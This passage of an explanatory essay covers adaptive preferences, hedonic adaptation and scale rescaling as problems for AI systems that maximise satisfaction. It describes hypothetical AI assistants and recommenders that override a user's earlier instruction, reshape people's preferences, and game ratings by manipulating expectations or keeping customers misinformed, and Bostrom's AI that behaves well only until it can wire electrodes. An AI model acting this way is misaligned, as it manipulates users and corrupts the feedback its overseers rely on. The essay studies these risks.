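# Maximising Happiness and the Risk of Engineered Preferences: Hedonic Adaptation, Adaptive Preferences and the Gaming of Satisfaction Measures

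## What are adaptive preferences, and why do they matter to a system that maximises happiness?

An adaptive preference is a preference shaped by the options a person has, or believes they have. People who cannot get something often stop wanting it, and people who have lived for years with little may come to ask for little. This makes satisfaction an imperfect guide to how well a life is going, a problem philosophers and economists have debated for decades. Designers of AI systems now face the same problem, because a system built to make people satisfied can succeed either by improving their circumstances or by changing what they want, expect and believe until they are satisfied with the circumstances they already have.

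Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an invented example of the second route. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she asks it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. It is already unclear which request the assistant should follow. Now suppose that its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and that during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health led to more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. By that standard, its best option is to ignore her first request, calm her down and support the habit she had wanted to break. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did.

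Alice's satisfaction is real, and a measure of it would be accurate. But she never got the help she asked for, and the Alice who made the first request might have found the outcome horrifying. Carroll and colleagues ask whether anyone should call such an assistant aligned, where alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with people's preferences or values. Alice's new contentment with fast food is an engineered preference, meaning one that a system produced because it is easier to satisfy or scores better. Training that keeps whatever scores well is enough to produce this preference, even if the assistant has no plan to corrupt her.

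### Three accounts of welfare, and what people measure

Whether Alice has lost anything depends on what welfare is, that is, on what makes a person's life go well for that person. Three familiar accounts place the answer in the person's own feelings or attitudes. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. On the life-satisfaction view, a life goes well when the person who lives it judges, taking it as a whole, that it does. (Philosophers who defend "objective list" theories disagree with all of these. They count such things as friendship or good character towards welfare even if the person does not care about them, and those who put health on the list would say that Alice is worse off however pleased she is.)

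Each of the subjective accounts has a usual measure. Researchers measure pleasure by asking people at intervals through the day how they feel at that moment, and life satisfaction by asking them to rate their lives, often from 0 to 10. The thumbs-up and star ratings that software companies collect are also judgements, but of one answer or one session rather than of life as a whole.

For desires the usual measure is choice. Economists speak of "revealed preferences", the idea being that one can read what a person prefers from what the person picks. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how machine learning took over this idea, usually with some allowance for human error. The most common model gives the probability that a person makes choice *c* as

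P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the utility the person can expect from the choice and β is a number for how reliably the person picks the better option. With β at zero the choices are random; as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. Developers run the model backwards: they observe the choices and estimate the utilities that would explain them. Nothing in the formula records where those utilities came from. If a video service has spent a year cultivating someone's taste for a certain kind of clip, the person's choices will reveal that taste, and the estimate may be perfectly correct.

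There is good reason to rely on such measures, since they let people judge their own lives and spare economists and engineers from deciding what a good life is. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) grants that this restraint protects pluralism, but argues that it rests on assumptions that become fragile once AI systems shape the preferences they observe. Preferences that a system has helped form are no longer independent evidence of what is good for the person.

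### The fox and the grapes

The standard example of an adaptive preference comes from Aesop's fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and goes away declaring that they are sour. In his essay *Sour grapes* (1982), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to define "adaptive preference formation" as the process by which people adjust their aspirations to their possibilities. He called the resulting wants "adaptive preferences".

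Elster used the example against utilitarians, who judge actions and institutions by how much satisfaction they bring about. If the fox is kept away from the grapes, a utilitarian would say he loses nothing, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he was convinced that he could not have them, so his exclusion produced the preference that seems to excuse it. Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should determine what is just when wants may come from "a process that preempts the choice".

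The philosopher Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) that the fable is slightly off as an illustration. The grapes are not sour, so the fox is mistaken about the world, and tasting one could correct him. If he had instead stopped wanting grapes, or had come to want not to eat them, he would be making no mistake and his desire would be satisfied. This case is harder because no information will bring the old desire back. Both may be happening in Alice's story. Soothing her could mean giving her a false belief about her health, or it could mean that she knows the risks as well as before but no longer minds them.

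Holton also points out that if people's preferences were infinitely adaptive, whatever anyone did would satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy preferences would give no guidance. Real people's preferences are presumably nowhere near that adaptive, but the point matters for a machine that follows the instruction. If every course of action led to equal satisfaction, the machine would choose the one that required the least effort or resources, even if the difference was small.

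Elster's own notion is narrower than the phrase "adaptive preference" may suggest. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, he had in mind one type of adaptation, which happens below the level of consciousness, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have. Holton contrasts this with the Stoic or the Buddhist, who sets out deliberately to bring desire into line with the world and may be quite rational in doing so. The fox has no such project; something pulls his desires into place behind his back. (Elster, and after him Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, drew moral conclusions from cases of this kind, which need an argument of their own.)

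Alice does not quite fit Elster's definition either, because nobody put healthy food out of her reach. Like the fox, she came to want what was easy to supply, but an assistant changed her preference by talking to her. The two processes can also combine. If a recommender system stopped showing long documentaries, its users might stop looking for them and have no complaints a year later. That would be sour grapes in Elster's sense, with a machine controlling which options were within reach.

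Adaptive preferences are easy to confuse with hedonic adaptation, in which a lasting change in circumstances gradually has less effect on how a person feels. Someone who has to move to a smaller flat may mind the cramped rooms less after some months, but would still take a larger flat at the same rent. This is hedonic adaptation, because her feeling has weakened but she still wants more space. If she instead comes to think that large flats are a burden and would turn the offer down, her preference has adapted, whatever has happened to her feelings. The two often occur together, and either may raise a satisfaction rating by the same amount, so the rating is not a reliable way to tell them apart.

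### Optimisers, reward functions and Goodhart's law

This becomes an engineering problem mainly when a system or institution selects actions by how much they raise a satisfaction measure, rather than just monitoring the measure. Any system or institution that does so is an optimiser. Examples include a company that promotes managers based on their customer ratings and a program that tries thousands of ways of wording a reply and keeps those that users like.

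In AI, the measure is usually expressed as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell calls this part of the "standard model" of his field, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, a system is given a reward function and learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards over time, typically with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Russell objects that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine will pursue what they did state.

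Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general form of this complaint. In its popular version, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. To see one way this can happen, suppose that the human dieticians with satisfied clients are mostly the ones who give good help. The link holds because of how dieticians ordinarily behave; few of them experiment systematically with flattery. Now suppose an optimiser searches a much larger range of behaviour for whatever raises client satisfaction. It will find good advice, but also everything else that raises satisfaction, including methods that no dietician had used. If some of those methods are easier or more reliable than good advice, the search will settle on them.

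In textbook cases of Goodhart's law, the score stops tracking the quantity it was meant to measure, as when pupils learn the test and not the subject. Alice's satisfaction does go up, so her score is accurate, but her satisfaction is no longer tied to whatever made it seem worth maximising. Better measurement would help with the pupils but probably not with Alice, because she will truthfully say she is satisfied however the question is put.

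### From electrodes to tastes

The worry entered the study of AI in a more dramatic form. In *Superintelligence*, a book on machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so the programmer must define it, ultimately in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Defining it in other human terms, such as "enjoyment", doesn't solve the problem, because those terms would need defining too.

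Bostrom calls one possible result "perverse instantiation": the system achieves the goal as written, but by a means that its makers did not foresee and would reject. John Danaher retells several of his examples in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Told to make people smile, a superintelligent system might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Told to make people happy, it could implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, describes a case that develops over time. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do so only by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money, which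 pleases everyone, including the sponsor. When it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes would work better, it uses them instead. It behaved well earlier because it had fewer options, so that behaviour was not evidence of a different goal.

The natural objection is that such a clever machine would know what its makers meant. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises Bostrom's reply that the machine would know, but its goal would be to make people smile, not to do what its makers meant. Danaher reports that some critics think this assumes one particular way of building AI, and he is unsure what to make of arguments that rely so heavily on what a superintelligence might conceivably do. The critics have a point about current practice, since developers of language models do not define happiness in code. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a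 common way to train these models, they collect people's judgements of a model's answers, fit a reward function to those judgements and train the model to score well on it. That avoids much of Bostrom's coding problem, but the reward now depends on what people approve of, and the model's answers can affect that.

Russell's version of the worry is closer to such systems. His example is the software that selects content on social media, typically to maximise clickthrough, the rate at which users click on what they see. He argues that, as well as learning what people like, this software will learn to change them so that their clicks become more predictable. His evidence is thin, since he cites a magazine article he co-wrote and says only that the effect "may" be contributing to polarisation. But his account of what the objective permits is clear, and the process he describes requires neither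 surgery nor superintelligence.

Russell sees this problem in his own proposal as well as in systems that maximise clicks. He wants machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences, which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. He lists the plasticity of human preferences among the open problems for this design. Philosophers have to work out how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change, and engineers have to make sure that AI systems gain no incentive to change preferences "in order to make them easier to satisfy". The problem therefore arises wherever a system's objective refers to preferences it can influence, even if that objective is nobler than clicks.

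According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Carroll and co-authors formalised this problem in 2022 for recommender systems, which gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In 2024 they extended the analysis to AI alignment in general, with a mathematical model in which the reward function itself can change.

Bostrom's electrodes and Alice's assistant both raise happiness without doing what anyone asked for. The electrodes produce pleasure directly, bypassing the person's judgement. This requires physical access to the brain, and onlookers would see at once that something had gone wrong. At first, it also succeeds on only one of the three accounts of welfare, because the sponsor feels wonderful but did not want to become, in Bostrom's phrase, "a grinning idiot". Alice's assistant slowly reshapes her expectations and tastes by ordinary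 means, such as what it recommends, praises and leaves out. She feels better than she did, gets the food she now wants and, if asked, gives a high rating. She therefore scores well on pleasure, desire and satisfaction, so switching from one subjective measure to another would not reveal the reshaping.

Slow changes to people's preferences are also hard to object to in general, because they happen by ordinary means. Teachers and friends change what people want, and often do them good by it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that people's preferences are partly constructed through interaction, including with AI systems, and that judging a system by whether it satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish one that respects human agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what people come to want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* describes a case without persuasion,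 in which an AI delegate acts faithfully on the objective a person gave it while gradually narrowing the person's capacity to revise that objective. The person gets a satisfactory response to each request, and a log of requests and ratings might contain nothing alarming.

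## How far do people get used to better and worse lives?

If people soon get used to changes in their lives, a system that has to keep them satisfied gains little from improving their lives and loses little from harming them. So it matters how much hedonic adaptation happens without anyone engineering it. The evidence suggests that people adapt fully to some events, partly at best to disability, and hardly at all to unemployment. Popular accounts overstate adaptation when they say that lottery winners end up no happier than anyone else and that people with paralysis regain their old spirits.

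### The treadmill and the set point

The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the hedonic treadmill in 1971. They built on adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge a stimulus against the level they are used to. Lukewarm water, for example, feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water. Brickman and Campbell extended this theory from perception to whole lives. A pay rise feels good because it exceeds a person's reference level, the standard of habit, expectation and comparison against which she judges what she has. After a while the new salary becomes the standard and the pleasure goes. She needs another rise to feel it again, like someone on a treadmill who keeps walking without getting anywhere. In this first version of the theory, everyone returns to the same neutral point.

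Set-point theory concerns where people return to, and why. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen argued in 1996, from studies of twins, that each person has a level of their own and that genes largely determine it. They attributed 44 to 52 per cent of the variation in well-being to genetic differences, and estimated that the share approaches 80 per cent for the part of well-being that stays stable over the years. Income, education and marital status each explained very little. An essay by reductholism, *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project*, puts the difference well: the treadmill is a process, and set-point theory offers a cause for the baseline to which that process leads. It is possible to accept one without the other. A person might return reliably to a baseline that her habits and culture set, or she might have a strong inherited tendency towards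 cheerfulness and still be worse off for good after losing her job. (Usage varies. The economists Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, use "set-point theory" for the idea that people adapt fully to everything.)

It is also easy to read too much into the twin figures, because a share of variation describes only differences among the people studied, in the circumstances they happened to live in. If very few of them have a severe disability, disability will explain little of the variation in happiness, even if it makes each disabled person much less happy.

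Psychologists have since loosened the original theory to allow that the degree of adaptation may depend on personality and that the baseline may lie above neutral, as *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) notes. The paper also describes an early test in which Bruce Headey and Alexander Wearing followed Australians for eight years. They found that people reacted strongly to good and bad events and then tended to return to their earlier levels. But they grouped many events together, some of them minor, so their result doesn't show whether people recover from the worst ones.

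### What the 1978 lottery study found

The most famous evidence for the treadmill comes from *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, which Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published in 1978. They interviewed 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery, 22 controls from the same areas, and 29 people left paraplegic or quadriplegic by accidents. Each person rated their happiness at that stage of life from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96.

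The winners' small lead over the controls could be a statistical fluke, as Replication Index (2026) notes, but the accident victims rated themselves almost a full point below the controls, and that difference was statistically significant. Oswald and Powdthavee complain that people often cite the study as showing that paraplegics are as happy as the able-bodied, when its data show the opposite. Brickman and his co-authors were surprised that the victims' average was above the midpoint of the scale, so that they were less unhappy than one might expect. This suggests that outsiders misjudge how happy accident victims are, but it is compatible with a large and permanent loss of happiness.

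The winners took less pleasure than the controls in everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. This result fits the theory better, because if a jackpot raises the reference level, ordinary pleasures should seem duller by comparison.

A more serious weakness than the small samples is that nobody had asked these people how happy they were before the lottery or the accident, so their later ratings cannot show how much their happiness had changed. Clark and colleagues point out that outgoing people who take risks may be both happier than average and more likely to suffer a spinal injury. In that case, comparing injured people with ordinary controls would understate the loss. *Replication Index* makes the more basic objection that adaptation-level theory cannot explain why some people find lasting happiness, such as couples who live together contentedly for fifty years.

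### Disability, widowhood and unemployment

Panel studies avoid the first of these problems by interviewing the same people every year. When some of them become disabled or lose a job, researchers can compare each person's answers before and after. Economists usually do this with "fixed effects", which remove the influence of anything constant about a person, such as a cheerful temperament.

Oswald and Powdthavee applied this method to a British panel in which people rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. They split people whose disability stopped them from working into those who could manage daily activities, such as climbing stairs and getting dressed, and those who could not. The average rating was 5.28 for people without a disability, 4.69 for disabled people who could manage these activities and 4.05 for those who could not.

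These averages mix people who became disabled last year with people who have lived with a disability for a decade. To separate them, Oswald and Powdthavee added to their equations a measure of how much of the recent past each person had spent disabled. If current disability has a smaller effect on people who have been disabled for longer, they count the difference as adaptation. They estimated adaptation at about 50 per cent for moderate disability and 30 per cent for severe disability, and found much the same in German data. So if a severe disability at first lowered someone's rating by one point, a drop of about 0.7 points would remain. They call their calculations illustrative and ask for more research on other data.

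The psychologist Richard Lucas reached a gloomier conclusion from the same two national surveys. In a 2007 article he followed 679 people in one survey and 272 in the other, from years before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and then barely recovered. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average; in the British data it was 1.27 points.) Oswald and Powdthavee think the disagreement comes from the statistics, though they admit they cannot be certain. Lucas used multilevel models, which draw partly on comparisons between different people, and the signs of adaptation are clearer when each person is compared only with herself. The dispute hardly matters for the treadmill theory, which predicts full recovery, because the two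 sides disagree only about whether people recover by half or not at all.

Newer British data also show a substantial initial loss. In a doctoral thesis using nine waves of a survey from 2009 to 2018, Poole (2022) found that severe but short-term disabilities lowered life satisfaction by around half a point on a 7-point scale in the year they began.

For widowhood and unemployment, the most useful source is the study by Clark and colleagues, because it treats six events in the same way. They used a German panel from 1984 to 2003, with over 130,000 yearly answers on a scale from 0 to 10. They estimated each event's effect separately for the first year, the second year and so on, with five years or more as the last category. These effects would all be about the same size if people did not adapt, and the last would be indistinguishable from zero if they adapted completely.

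The lasting effect on satisfaction was indistinguishable from zero for widowhood, marriage, divorce, the birth of a child and being laid off. This does not prove full recovery, because the sample included only 123 men who lost their wives and 377 women who lost their husbands, and a study of groups that small could easily miss a modest permanent loss. Studies of divorce also disagree. Clark and colleagues cite one that found only partial adaptation in Germany and another that found people in Britain ended up more satisfied than before. Part of the difficulty is choosing the baseline. Satisfaction often starts to shift years before an event, so a researcher who uses the last year of a failing marriage as the baseline will overestimate how well people recover from divorce.

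Unemployment was the exception, as Clark and colleagues found little sign that men adapted to it, even though their sample included 1,087 men who became unemployed, many more than were widowed. Clark had earlier concluded from three panels covering several European countries that unemployment broadly starts off bad and stays bad.

People recover from a layoff but not from unemployment, probably because the study's categories cover different people. A man counts as unemployed for three years only if he is still out of work at each interview, whereas someone who was laid off three years ago may have found a new job within weeks. The contrast suggests that people can get over the shock of losing a job but do not get used to being without one. This explanation would also fit disability, since the pain and the lost activities continue, but it is incomplete, because widowhood also lasts and people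 seem to recover from it much better.

Even where ratings recover, it might be because people have started to use the scale differently. Prati and Senik (2026) raise this possibility for the disability results in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, a paper on the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average life satisfaction stays flat through decades of economic growth.

### Swedish lottery winners, up to 22 years later

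Lotteries have a great advantage over disability and divorce as a subject for research because chance decides who wins. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, used this far more thoroughly than Brickman's team could, by comparing people who had the same odds but drew different prizes. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and year of birth who held the same number of tickets in the same month and did not win a large prize.

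In 2016, between 5 and 22 years after the draw, Sweden's statistics agency sent these players a questionnaire that did not mention lotteries and received 3,362 responses. The prizes totalled about $277 million. Lindqvist and colleagues had published their analysis plan before they saw any answers, which left them little room to pick a flattering result.

They found that each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.07 of a point on the scale from 0 to 10, so if the effect grows in proportion to the prize, $500,000 would add about a third of a point. Spread over twenty years, $100,000 is only about $6,000 a year, and for that much extra income the effect is about as large as one would predict by comparing the life satisfaction of richer and poorer Swedes.

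The gain also showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, the estimate was 0.058 standard deviations, if anything higher than for the whole sample. Lindqvist and colleagues acknowledge that early and late winners may differ in other ways, since the year of the win was not randomised. A survey that starts five years after the draw cannot detect a rise in happiness that faded within months. Some adaptation may well have happened by then, but it was not complete.

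The same $100,000 had no clear effect on feelings. It raised happiness by an estimated 0.016 standard deviations and an index of mental health by 0.013, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. For the happiness measure, people answered "All things considered, how happy would you say that you are?", and for the index they reported how often they had recently experienced various good and bad feelings. The winners' feelings may have adapted while their judgement of their lives did not, or the money may never have done much for their daily mood. Without a rating from soon after the win, there is no way to tell. Most of the gain in life satisfaction seems to have come through satisfaction with finances, which rose by 0.067 standard deviations. Of the effects on the four measures, only this one appeared to weaken over the years.

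The Swedish study also changes how the 1978 result looks. Lindqvist and colleagues converted Brickman's figures to the same units and got an effect on happiness of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, almost identical to their own 0.016. So the old numbers were not far off, at least for happiness. The mistake was to read a small and uncertain difference between two groups of 22 people as evidence that wealth makes no lasting difference at all. (A lottery still cannot settle what happens when everybody gets richer together, because it lifts the winner above neighbours whose incomes stay where they were.)

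### An equation for momentary happiness

Yearly surveys show that reference levels move, but they are too coarse to show how a particular expectation affects a particular feeling. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) studied this over minutes in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. They had 26 people make a long series of choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and asked them every few choices how happy they felt at that moment. *Stronger coupling of emotional instability with reward processing in borderline personality disorder*, a later study that copied the task, illustrates the set-up. The gamble had two equally likely results, the sure amount lay between them, and the participants knew the odds.

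How much people had earned so far did not explain their happiness. What explained it was a combination of what they had recently expected and how the results had compared with those expectations:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Here *t* is the current trial, and each sum runs over all trials *j* from the first up to *t*. The terms are as follows:

- w₀ is the person's baseline. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, a later paper that uses the same equation, treats it as a happiness set point.
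- CRⱼ is the "certain reward", the sure amount, if the person chose it on trial *j*. If she gambled, it is zero.
- EVⱼ is the "expected value" of the gamble, if she chose it: the average of what it might pay. For an even chance of £10 or nothing, this is £5.
- RPEⱼ is the "reward prediction error", the result minus the expected value. In the same gamble it is +£5 for a win and −£5 for a loss.
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that record how strongly each kind of event affects this person.
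- γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which makes older events count for less.

In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, a later study by the same group, the three weights were all positive on average and γ averaged 0.67. At that value, an event from five trials ago has about 13 per cent of the influence of one that has just happened.

The equation has held up fairly well. Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness* reports that it also worked for 18,420 people who played a version of the task on their phones, and that activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, predicted changes in happiness. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues' *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* repeated the study in 2021 with a plan registered in advance. FORRT, an open-science project that catalogues replications, lists theirs as successful, with results "mostly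 confirmed".

The common reading of the equation, that low expectations are the secret of happiness, is half right. Suppose a restaurant meal is equally likely to deserve any whole mark from 1 to 10. An optimist who expects a 7 will be pleasantly surprised only by an 8, 9 or 10, so three times in ten. A pessimist who expects a 3 will be pleasantly surprised seven times in ten. The average meal deserves 5.5, so the optimist's average surprise is −1.5 and the pessimist's is +2.5. In the equation, this 4-point difference makes the pessimist happier by 4w₃ on average once the food arrives.

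But expectations also have their own term, with a positive weight. Before the meal, the pessimist has less to look forward to, so her happiness is lower by 4w₂. Her net advantage afterwards is 4(w₃ − w₂). If surprises and expectations had equal weights, she would be no happier after the meal for having been pessimistic, and she would have been less happy before it.

Her advantage is also temporary unless something keeps her from learning. After enough visits both diners will expect about 5.5, and good and bad surprises will cancel out. But the expectation term does not cancel out. As long as the meals stay good, each new one gives her something to look forward to, and in the model her happiness settles above the baseline. So even this equation, which includes forgetting and surprise, does not produce a full treadmill, because only the part of happiness that comes from surprise wears off.

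These findings may not carry over to ordinary life. The ratings covered minutes, the stakes were small, and the experimenters told participants the true odds. The experiments did not test what happens when someone deliberately makes a person too pessimistic. The right definition of surprise may also vary with the situation. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* compared several versions of the equation in a task where people had to learn the odds for themselves. When the odds were stable, a version based on the probability of winning explained 58 per cent of the variation in happiness, against 43 per cent for one based on the amounts of money. In that task, happiness depended more on whether people won against the odds than on how much they won.

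### What an optimiser could exploit

When people adapt only partly to a lasting harm, it keeps lowering their satisfaction score, but by less than it did at first. How much less depends on the kind of harm.

An optimiser that judges changes by later satisfaction ratings has a reason to prefer harms that people get used to. Suppose a company can save the same amount by making either of two changes to its service. Both lower users' satisfaction by one point at first, but after a year users have recovered half a point from one change and nothing from the other. A company that looks only at the ratings a year later will choose the change that users have partly got used to. That may be the right choice, since people who mind less are suffering less. But the later rating leaves out the earlier months, when they minded more, and it does not show whether they would still prefer the old service.

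Courts face a similar choice when they set damages for disability. Oswald and Powdthavee calculate how much money would restore a disabled person's former well-being, and show that the amount falls as she adapts. A judge who used that standard would award less to people whose satisfaction recovered faster, even if their physical losses were identical. Likewise, a system that allocated help by satisfaction ratings would withdraw it first from people who had learned to cope.

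An optimiser can also raise ratings by manipulating expectations. If people rate a service after they receive it, then under the equation, promising too little raises ratings, provided that surprises weigh more than anticipation. If they rate it beforehand, based only on the promise, promising too much raises ratings. Both tricks fail if customers learn what the service is really like, so a system that relied on them would do best with new or forgetful customers, or would have to keep its customers misinformed. It could also raise ratings without deception by holding back an improvement and releasing it in small, unexpected steps.

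The same evidence also shows limits to what such tactics can achieve. Unemployment and disability keep people's ratings lower for years, and Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied with their lives a decade after the draw. An optimiser can therefore achieve a lasting rise in its score by improving people's circumstances. Whether it does this or works on their expectations instead will depend on which takes fewer resources per point gained.

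## Does the feeling change, or only the way people use the scale?

Between 1959 and 2008, income per person in the United States almost tripled after inflation. Over the same years, Americans' average rating of their own lives rose only from about 6.6 to 7.1 out of 10. Prati and Senik point out that most of that rise coincides with switches from one survey to another. This is a case of the Easterlin paradox, named after the economist Richard Easterlin. The flat trend is puzzling because at any one time richer people are more satisfied than poorer people, and richer countries more than poorer ones.

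Perhaps people got used to being richer and feel no better than their grandparents did. Or perhaps they do feel better but have become stricter about what deserves a 7. The second possibility would be rescaling, a change in what the points of a rating scale mean to the person answering. The same doubt applies to the partial recovery in satisfaction reported by people with disabilities.

(Some economists deny that there is a paradox to explain. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers dispute the flat trend, and Prati and Senik accept that it does not hold in China or in Central and Eastern Europe. A comment on the forum post *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* relays the reply by Easterlin and O'Connor that such critics look at too short a period.)

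### Harder to satisfy, or stricter with the scale?

Let *c* stand for a person's circumstances, such as her income, and *r* for her reference level. Let *h* be how satisfied she actually feels, which researchers call latent satisfaction because they cannot observe it, and let LS be the life satisfaction she reports. She uses some rule *f* to turn the feeling into a number. Prati and Senik write the treadmill explanation as

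LS = f(h(c, r))

and the rescaling explanation as

LS = f(h(c), r)

On the treadmill explanation, a person's standards affect the feeling itself, so she becomes harder to satisfy as her life improves. On the rescaling explanation, her feeling depends only on her circumstances, and her standards affect only the number she picks, so as her life improves she becomes more satisfied but rates her satisfaction more strictly.

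A series of ratings cannot show whether a person's feeling has adapted or only her use of the scale has changed. Suppose her circumstances improve from 10 to 12 while her standards rise from 3 to 5. If her feeling is the difference between the two, it stays at 7, and she reports 7 both times. If her feeling instead equals her circumstances, it rises from 10 to 12, but she still reports 7 both times if she subtracts her standards when she answers.

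Measuring people's standards directly doesn't help much, because rising standards could change either how people feel or how they use the scale. One study compared people who won a lottery to migrate to New Zealand with applicants who lost. The migrants' real incomes rose considerably, and they placed themselves higher than before they moved, yet their well-being scores did not rise. The researchers attributed this to rescaling, but the migrants may also have started to want what their new neighbours had.

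The wording of the questions gives some reason to take rescaling seriously. The American figures come from the Cantril ladder, which asks people to place themselves on a ladder that runs from the worst possible life for them to "the best possible life for you". What people think is possible depends on what they see around them. Someone who answered in 1959 had never seen a mobile phone or a modern cancer ward, so the top of the ladder probably represented a more modest life to her than it would to her granddaughter.

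### How a scale shifts or stretches

Prati and Senik assume that people match 0 to the worst life they think possible and 10 to the best, and divide the range between them into equal steps. The report is then

LS = (h − k) / d

where *k* is how far the worst possible life has moved since the start of the study, and *d* is the distance from the worst possible life to the best, divided by 10. At the start *k* is 0 and *d* is 1, so people report exactly what they feel.

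A person whose latent satisfaction stays at 8 can report a lower rating because her scale has changed, even though she feels the same. If the best life she can imagine gets better and the scale stretches by a tenth, *d* becomes 1.1 and she reports 8 / 1.1, or about 7.3. If instead both ends of the scale shift up by two points, *k* becomes 2 and she reports 6.

Many people report such changes in themselves. When Prati and Senik asked 1,627 Americans how their idea of the best possible life compared with five years earlier, 42 per cent said it was higher, 20 per cent said it was lower and the rest saw no change. About half said their idea of the worst possible life had changed. Only 30 per cent thought neither had changed. This is weak evidence, since people may not know how they used a scale five years ago, but it suggests that some people do rescale.

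### Rebuilding the past from memory

Health researchers use the then-test to detect rescaling, a method that goes back to work by Howard and his co-authors in 1979. Suppose a patient rates her quality of life at 6 before treatment. After treatment, she rates her current quality of life and re-rates how it was before. If she now gives her earlier state a 4, and remembers it correctly, her use of the scale has changed. Her improvement should then be measured by comparing the two ratings she gave after treatment.

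A similar result appears in the 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims, where the people with paralysis rated their lives before the accident higher than the controls rated theirs. This may have been nostalgia, or the accident may have changed how they used the scale, so that they gave an ordinary life a higher score.

Prati and Senik apply this idea to whole countries. Let R_t be the rating that people give at time *t* to their lives in the previous period. They give it on today's scale, so if they remember correctly

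R_t = (h_{t−1} − k_t) / d_t

Subtracting this from today's rating removes the shift and leaves the change in feeling, measured in today's steps:

LS_t − R_t = (h_t − h_{t−1}) / d_t

Prati and Senik group the American surveys into five-year periods. In 1959–63, people rated their lives at 6.59 on average. In 1964–68, they rated their current lives at 6.81 and their lives five years earlier at 5.92. If their memories were accurate, people now gave 5.92 to a life they had previously rated 6.59, so they had become stricter in how they used the scale.

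There are still too many unknowns, because a stretch and a shift could each produce this gap. Prati and Senik therefore calculate latent satisfaction twice. First they assume that the worst possible life stays fixed and the scale only stretches or shrinks:

h_t = LS_t × ∏ LS_{n−1} / (R_n + m)

Then they assume that the scale keeps its length and only shifts:

h_t = LS_t + Σ (LS_{n−1} − R_n) − t·m

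The product and the sum run over all periods *n* from 1 to *t*, and *m* corrects for people's tendency to remember their past satisfaction as lower than it was. (The 2026 paper prints a plus sign before the last term, but its tables match the minus sign in Prati and Senik's 2024 slides.) With *m* at 0.12, latent satisfaction in 1964–68 is 6.81 × 6.59 / 6.04 = 7.43 in the stretch version and 6.81 + 0.55 = 7.36 in the shift version.

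They estimated *m* by asking 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to rate their lives as they had been on the earlier date. They treated any average difference between the two ratings as a memory error, because few people's ideas of the best possible life change much in two weeks. On average, people remembered being 0.12 points less satisfied than they had originally reported.

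To use this number for longer periods, Prati and Senik must assume that the average error is the same after five years as after two weeks. They tested part of that assumption by asking 557 people in Britain to recall incomes they had stated in earlier surveys. The average error was about the same for incomes from one and two years before.

### The United States, the pandemic and Ukraine

The reconstructed figures differ sharply from the reported ones.

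| Period | Reported satisfaction | Reconstructed, if the scale stretches or shrinks | Reconstructed, if the scale shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1959–63 to 2004–08 | 6.59 → 7.11 | 6.59 → 17.21 | 6.59 → 12.68 |
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 → 7.69 | 7.30 → 6.71 | 7.30 → 6.71 |
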